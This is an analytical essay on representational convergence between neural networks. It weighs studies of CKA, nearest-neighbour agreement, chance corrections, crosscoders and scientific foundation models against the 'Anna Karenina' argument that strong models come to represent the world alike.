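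Joint training can exaggerate how much models share. A crosscoder is another kind of joint dictionary, often used to find differences between two models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found 18,940 shared features and only 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model, but it also concludes that the standard method overestimates sharing when the two models' activations differ substantially. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), a standard crosscoder practically never produces a feature that belongs strictly to one model, because training pushes every feature to help reconstruct both. The version introduced in that paper reserves part of the dictionary for each model. The true overlap between two language models probably lies between what separate and joint dictionaries suggest.

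### Noise, rare skills and artefacts

A feature that appears in one model but not another could be noise that the model doesn't use, part of a rare skill, or an artefact of the method that found it.

Researchers can check whether a feature is an artefact by running the method again on the same model. If the feature disappears, its absence from a second model is weak evidence that the two models differ. Another useful control is to run the method on an untrained network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but an automatic system could still write high-scoring explanations for some features. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a feature is real.

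Ablation, which means deleting a feature and measuring the damage, can help identify noise. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Deleting the unstable features still did much less damage, both to the reconstruction of activations and to next-token prediction. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words.

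Average loss over ordinary text can hide a feature's importance to a rare skill. Suppose a feature is active on 0.18% of tokens, and removing it cuts the probability the model gives the correct next token there to a third. The loss on those tokens rises by about 1.1, but the average loss by only 0.002. A researcher would probably dismiss the feature as noise, even though the model loses most of its ability in that narrow area without it.

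The damage from deleting a feature has to be measured on inputs where the feature is active. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and it had no close counterpart in the other run. A researcher could collect such citations, delete the feature and see whether the model gets worse at predicting them. If the model does just as well, the feature is noise as far as these citations are concerned. If it does worse, the researcher can test a second model that seems to lack the feature. A second model that predicts the citations as well as the first did with its feature intact must represent the same information in another form, while one that does worse lacks the skill.

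These outcomes affect the Anna Karenina argument differently. Noise lowers CKA but doesn't affect what a linear readout can recover. A rare skill that only one model has doesn't contradict the argument, which applies only to tasks that both models perform. But it limits how the argument can be used, because two models with equal scores on every benchmark may still differ in skills that no benchmark tests. The most damaging case would be two models that both predict the citations well from representations that no linear map connects.

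### Whether added width is useful

Yamins and Nayebi argue that wider layers do more useful work, and their theorems guarantee little if the added width is mostly surplus. The number of universal neurons seems to suggest that it is. GPT2-small has 36,864 neurons in its MLP layers and GPT2-medium has 98,304, but Gurnee and colleagues' figures imply about 1,530 universal neurons in the smaller model and 1,250 in the larger one. If the added neurons were doing work that every good language model has to do in the same way, the number of universal neurons should have gone up.

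That is weak evidence for surplus capacity because it rests on two model sizes and the disputed baseline. The larger model might also spread shared features over more neurons or hold copies of them. Mahner and colleagues found almost no relation between a vision model's number of parameters and its universality, but they reduced every model to 50 dimensions, which would hide most of the effect of extra width.

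The two views also leave out the possibility that added width could be useful without being shared. For instance, each model could use it to learn different rare facts. Researchers could distinguish the three cases by training models of several widths on the same data, with several seeds at each width. They would count the directions that recur across seeds, then delete the others and measure the loss on both rare and ordinary inputs.

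| What added width holds | Number of shared directions | Damage from deleting unshared directions |
|---|---|---|
| Useful, shared features | Rises with width | Small |
| Useful features that differ between seeds | Levels off | Grows with width |
| Slack | Levels off | Small |

Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 autoencoders on a single trained GPT-2, so their deletions don't settle the matter. A feature that appears in all 96 could still be missing from a GPT-2 trained from another seed.

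## Whether strong models in use are alike

The slogan that Huh and colleagues took from Tolstoy is that strong models are alike and each weak model is weak in its own way. The argument from tasks supports only the claim about strong models. It is consistent with weak models failing in many different ways or all in the same way.

### Stitched networks and 78 vision models

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and stitched pairs of them together. The hybrids' error was at most about 3 percentage points higher than that of the network that supplied the upper layers. On ImageNet, stitching networks trained with labels to networks trained without them raised the error by up to 5 points. Linear CKA was inconsistent for the same kinds of comparison. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 for networks trained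 with and without labels, and it could fall to 0 for networks that differed only in their starting weights.

They also found that a weak network improved when they replaced its lower layers with those of a network that was wider or had been trained for longer or on more data. Its upper layers could use the better representation after a simple adjustment. This fits the claim about strong models but counts against the claim about weak ones, because these weak networks seem to have had poorer versions of the same representation.

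Networks trained on coarser labels were also compatible with the others. The argument from tasks doesn't easily explain this, since coarser labels rule out fewer representations. Training seems to have produced a compatible representation anyway.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with varied designs, datasets and training objectives. They grouped the models by how many tasks each could solve in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which tests how well a model transfers to new tasks. Within each group, they measured how often pairs of models agreed on the nearest neighbours of photographs of places. Agreement was highest among the models that solved the most tasks.

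Grouping models by how well they transfer suits the argument, because transfer reflects how many tasks a representation can support. But the models that transferred best may also have had more data or more similar training than the rest, and either could have made their representations alike.

### A score of 0.16

In the best-known part of the comparison, Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and checked whether the two kinds of model placed the same items near each other. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1. At that score, the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours, where chance would give 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

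CLIP, whose training included captions, agreed with language models more than the other vision models did. It agreed with them less after further training on ImageNet labels. The argument from tasks would predict this drop if sorting pictures into classes is the narrower task, but the further training also moved CLIP away from language, which could also explain the drop.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested what the score measures by enlarging the collection of pictures and captions from which neighbours are drawn. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. In a small collection, the nearest item to a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the nearest item might be a car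 in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make for a language model.

Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stayed stable when they let the neighbourhood grow with the collection by always taking the nearest 1% of items. The models are therefore much more alike in how they group items into broad categories than in which items they place closest together within a category.

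*From Plato to Aristotle* points out that looking for ten neighbours in a larger collection is a stricter test, so a falling score partly reflects the change of scale. But its measurements show that scores fell much further for some pairs of models than for others. As the collection grew from 256 images to 16,384, the typical score for a vision model and a language model fell by about 90%. The typical trends imply a fall of nearly 60% for two vision models and about 4% for two language models that differed only in their seeds.

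Short captions don't fully explain the gap between pictures and text. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures and found that agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. By linear CKA, agreement between vision and language models was then 83% to 92% of that between two vision models. By a measure that ranks all the distances between pictures, the figure was only 51% to 58%. Within single classes it was 77% to 85%, so fine detail alone doesn't explain the shortfall.

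They also used 55 language models to check whether the original trend continued. It didn't when they measured model strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Among models stronger than those in the 2024 study, agreement with vision models levelled off, and the old trend line predicted it worse than a simple average would. The trend partly continued when they used measures closer to predicting text. This doesn't necessarily count against the argument from tasks, because getting better at logic puzzles may not further constrain how a model represents captions.

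### How width and depth raise the scores

Comparisons between small and large models have a further problem, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) analyse in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Linear CKA rises with the width of the layers even if two representations are unrelated. Suppose two networks assign each of $n$ inputs a random vector with $d$ independent entries. Long random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so in both tables of dot products the largest entries are on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself. The tables then look alike, and the expected score is approximately

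$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.11 for 128 entries, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096. Real activations vary in fewer independent directions than they have entries, so the effect is smaller, but it still grows with the number of directions. Mutual nearest neighbours avoids this problem because its chance level is the same at any width.

Depth also raises scores by increasing the number of comparisons. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a high score, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600.

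Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score would be if the pictures and captions had nothing to do with each other:

1. Score every pair of layers on the real data and keep the highest score, $s$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one. Using the same shuffle for every layer, score all the pairs again and keep the highest score.
3. Repeat the shuffling a few hundred times.
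4. Find the threshold $c$ that only about 5% of the highest scores exceed.
5. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, for example.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 pictures and captions. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close together, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry is converging. They present this as a refinement of the platonic representation hypothesis rather than a refutation.

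### Whether the correction removes real convergence

*From Plato to Aristotle*, which appeared in October 2026, replies that the correction can itself remove or reverse a trend. CKA scores on shuffled data differ from layer to layer because some layers vary in more directions than others. The highest shuffled score therefore tends to come from the layers that vary in the most directions, while the highest real score may come from a different layer. In that case, the correction subtracts one layer's chance level from another layer's score.

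This can reverse a trend. In an invented example, a small and a large language model are each compared with the same vision model, at a middle layer and a late layer.

| Language model | Middle layer, real | Middle layer, shuffled | Late layer, real | Late layer, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Large | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The highest real score rises from 0.50 to 0.56, but the corrected score falls from 0.38 to 0.27 because the threshold, which comes from the late layer, rises from about 0.20 to about 0.40. If we instead correct the middle layer by its own chance level, its score rises from 0.44 to 0.51.

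For each of four families of language models, the reply reports the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only in Pythia, where the real scores grew faster with model size than the threshold did. When the team chose the middle or last layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. The team concludes that global convergence is still an open question.

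Their explanation seems right but incomplete. They had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would survive if they corrected each pair of layers separately before choosing the best, but it reversed then too. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three sizes each, too few for a convincing trend. The shuffling procedure is a sound way to test whether two models match better than chance at some layer, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the match grows with size, because the threshold can grow for reasons unrelated to the match.

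Whether to limit extreme activations is a smaller choice, but it mattered just as much. Huh and colleagues limit them before scaling every vector to the same length. When *From Plato to Aristotle* skipped this step, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbours. So even the growing agreement on neighbours, the finding that survived the correction, depends on how researchers prepare the data.

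### Shared neighbours at different distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing nearest-neighbour scores with CKA scores confuses two questions. One is whether models agree locally or globally, and the other is whether they agree on which inputs are related or on exact distances. To separate these, the researchers used a global measure that ignores distances. It is based on each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and scores two models by the share of links their trees have in common.

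After the correction for width and depth, agreement on these trees rose with capability much as agreement on neighbours did. The team then required agreement on distance too, by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight of

$$w = e^{-|\log (D_X / D_Y)|/\tau}$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are its lengths in the two models, after scaling, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. At $\tau = 0.01$, only 5.8% of the agreement on neighbours and 5.5% of the agreement on trees remained, and the rise with capability became much weaker.

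But that setting is so strict that a link whose length differs by 5% between the two models loses more than 99% of its weight. At $\tau = 1$, the scores kept 86% and 83% of their value, which suggests that models place shared neighbours at broadly similar distances, typically differing by roughly 15% to 20%.

Agreement between two models' trees is also less global than it seems, because it mostly repeats their agreement on nearest neighbours. Every tree includes the shortest link from each input, which is the link to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that these links made up about 88% of those that two models' trees shared.

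In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose a reason why neighbours could match better across models than distances. They suppose that each input has a few attributes from a large set, and that every model represents the input as a sum of directions, one for each attribute. Inputs that share many attributes will then be close together in every model, but the strengths of the attributes differ between models, so the distances vary. In wider layers the directions can be closer to perpendicular and interfere less with one another. If so, wide models may be more alike in some respects, even after the correction for chance similarity.

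### Untrained models and failed problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The models were more alike with random weights than after training, although according to the slogan weak models should differ from one another. Their average linear CKA was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Agreement on nearest neighbours also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435, so width can't easily account for the result.

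Untrained transformers can't solve any of these problems, but they mix the words of a problem in similar ways, and inputs with similar wording probably get similar vectors. Their similarity shows that models can score high without being competent, though it doesn't refute the argument from tasks, which concerns only competent models. A study that reports a CKA of 0.8 between two strong language models should also report the score for untrained models of the same design.

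The trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). This pattern was clear in science and misconceptions, and barely present in common sense. In mathematics it reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, while science questions allow several. This explanation applies the Anna Karenina argument to one subject at a time, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

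The absolute scores need caution because they vary widely between comparisons. The trained models score 0.612 in the comparison with untrained ones but 0.83 or more when the problems are grouped by difficulty. The smaller groups may explain part of the difference, since chance CKA rises as the number of inputs falls. The choice of layers probably matters too. The paper reports 0.274 for layers after the point where a readout can first predict whether the model will answer correctly, but 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison.

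### Fifty-nine models of molecules, materials and proteins

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 scientific models, including some that read molecules as strings of letters, some that take the positions of atoms in space, and some that read protein sequences. For small molecules, the representations in string-based and position-based models were more alike than those in language and vision models are.

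For materials like those in the models' training data, the results fit both halves of the slogan. The better a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representation resembled the best model's, and models that predicted badly also differed from one another. On large molecules unlike anything in most of the models' training data, almost all of them did badly, and their representations contained nearly the same limited information. Weak models therefore seem able to differ when they have learned something about a kind of input, but those that have learned little about it may all rely on the same crude features.

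The result also depends on the measure used. Agreement on close neighbours was higher for the familiar materials than for the unfamiliar molecules, but the reverse was true for overall geometry.

One exception is MACE-OFF, which predicted the energies of small molecules well but whose representation had little in common with those of other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that it is stuck in a local optimum, and they note that it does worse than a better-aligned model on a more varied set of molecules. This fits the argument from tasks if MACE-OFF is good at too narrow a range of tasks. But Edamadaka and colleagues also treat alignment with other good models as part of what makes a model general. If a good model counts as overfitted because it differs from the rest, no model could ever be a counterexample. The score on the more varied molecules is better evidence that MACE-OFF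 isn't general, because it doesn't depend on alignment.

### Breadth, data, design and size

Strong models tend to have broad abilities, but they also tend to be large, share a design and learn from overlapping data. Any of these could make them alike, and direct evidence supports each explanation.

Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on familiar materials, models with different designs but the same training data were more alike than models with the same design but different data. On unfamiliar molecules, design mattered more. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, as expected if each model were estimating the same quantity from a limited sample. If so, a model trained on more text would agree more with others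 even without additional tasks.

The number of comparisons also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 204 pairs come from only 12 language models, in three families, and 17 vision models. Within a family, the larger models are usually wider and deeper as well as more capable, and it is hard to separate these possible causes with so few models. These studies need access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models.

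Most of these studies measure similarity with CKA or nearest neighbours, which can give low scores to representations that differ only by a linear map plus a shift. Tasks with linear readouts don't rule out such differences, so low scores needn't count against the argument. A serious counterexample would be two models that are trained on the same data and good at the same wide range of tasks, but have no linear map between their representations at any layer. None of these studies tested for such a pair.

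Park's map experiment came close to isolating the effect of breadth. Researchers could test this effect at a larger scale by training several vision models of the same design on the same pictures, giving some models one kind of label and others twenty. They could then compare the representations of models that are similarly accurate on the labels they share. Without such experiments, the similarity of strong models is compatible with the argument from tasks but gives it little support.

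### What a shared representation is about

Even a perfect match between two models wouldn't settle what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes this point with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the system mistook the horse for one. But the state might equally represent "dog or horse in poor light", in which case there was no mistake. The state occurs in response to the same inputs either way. A table of similarities between inputs records only such patterns, so finding the same table in two models doesn't help us decide what the state represents.

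One influential answer is that a state's content depends on its function, meaning what it evolved to help the organism do. Donald Davidson's swamp example raises an objection to this view. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of a living person. The copy has no evolutionary history, so on this view its thoughts would be about nothing. In Nicholas Shea's version, functions can come from learning and feedback as well as evolution, and how the rest of the system uses the state also matters. A trained network could then have real representations, but one would have to study what its later layers do with them.

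Landau and Keren accept that models trained on large datasets may develop similar useful structures, but they object to the further conclusion that the models are converging on the structure of reality. The Anna Karenina argument avoids part of their criticism because it starts from what a readout has to do. The usual similarity scores don't take the readout into account. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, two models could have identical similarity tables even though the later layers of one use a certain direction to name the animal and the later layers of the other use it to name the ground. To find the difference, a researcher would have to delete that direction from each model and see which answers change.
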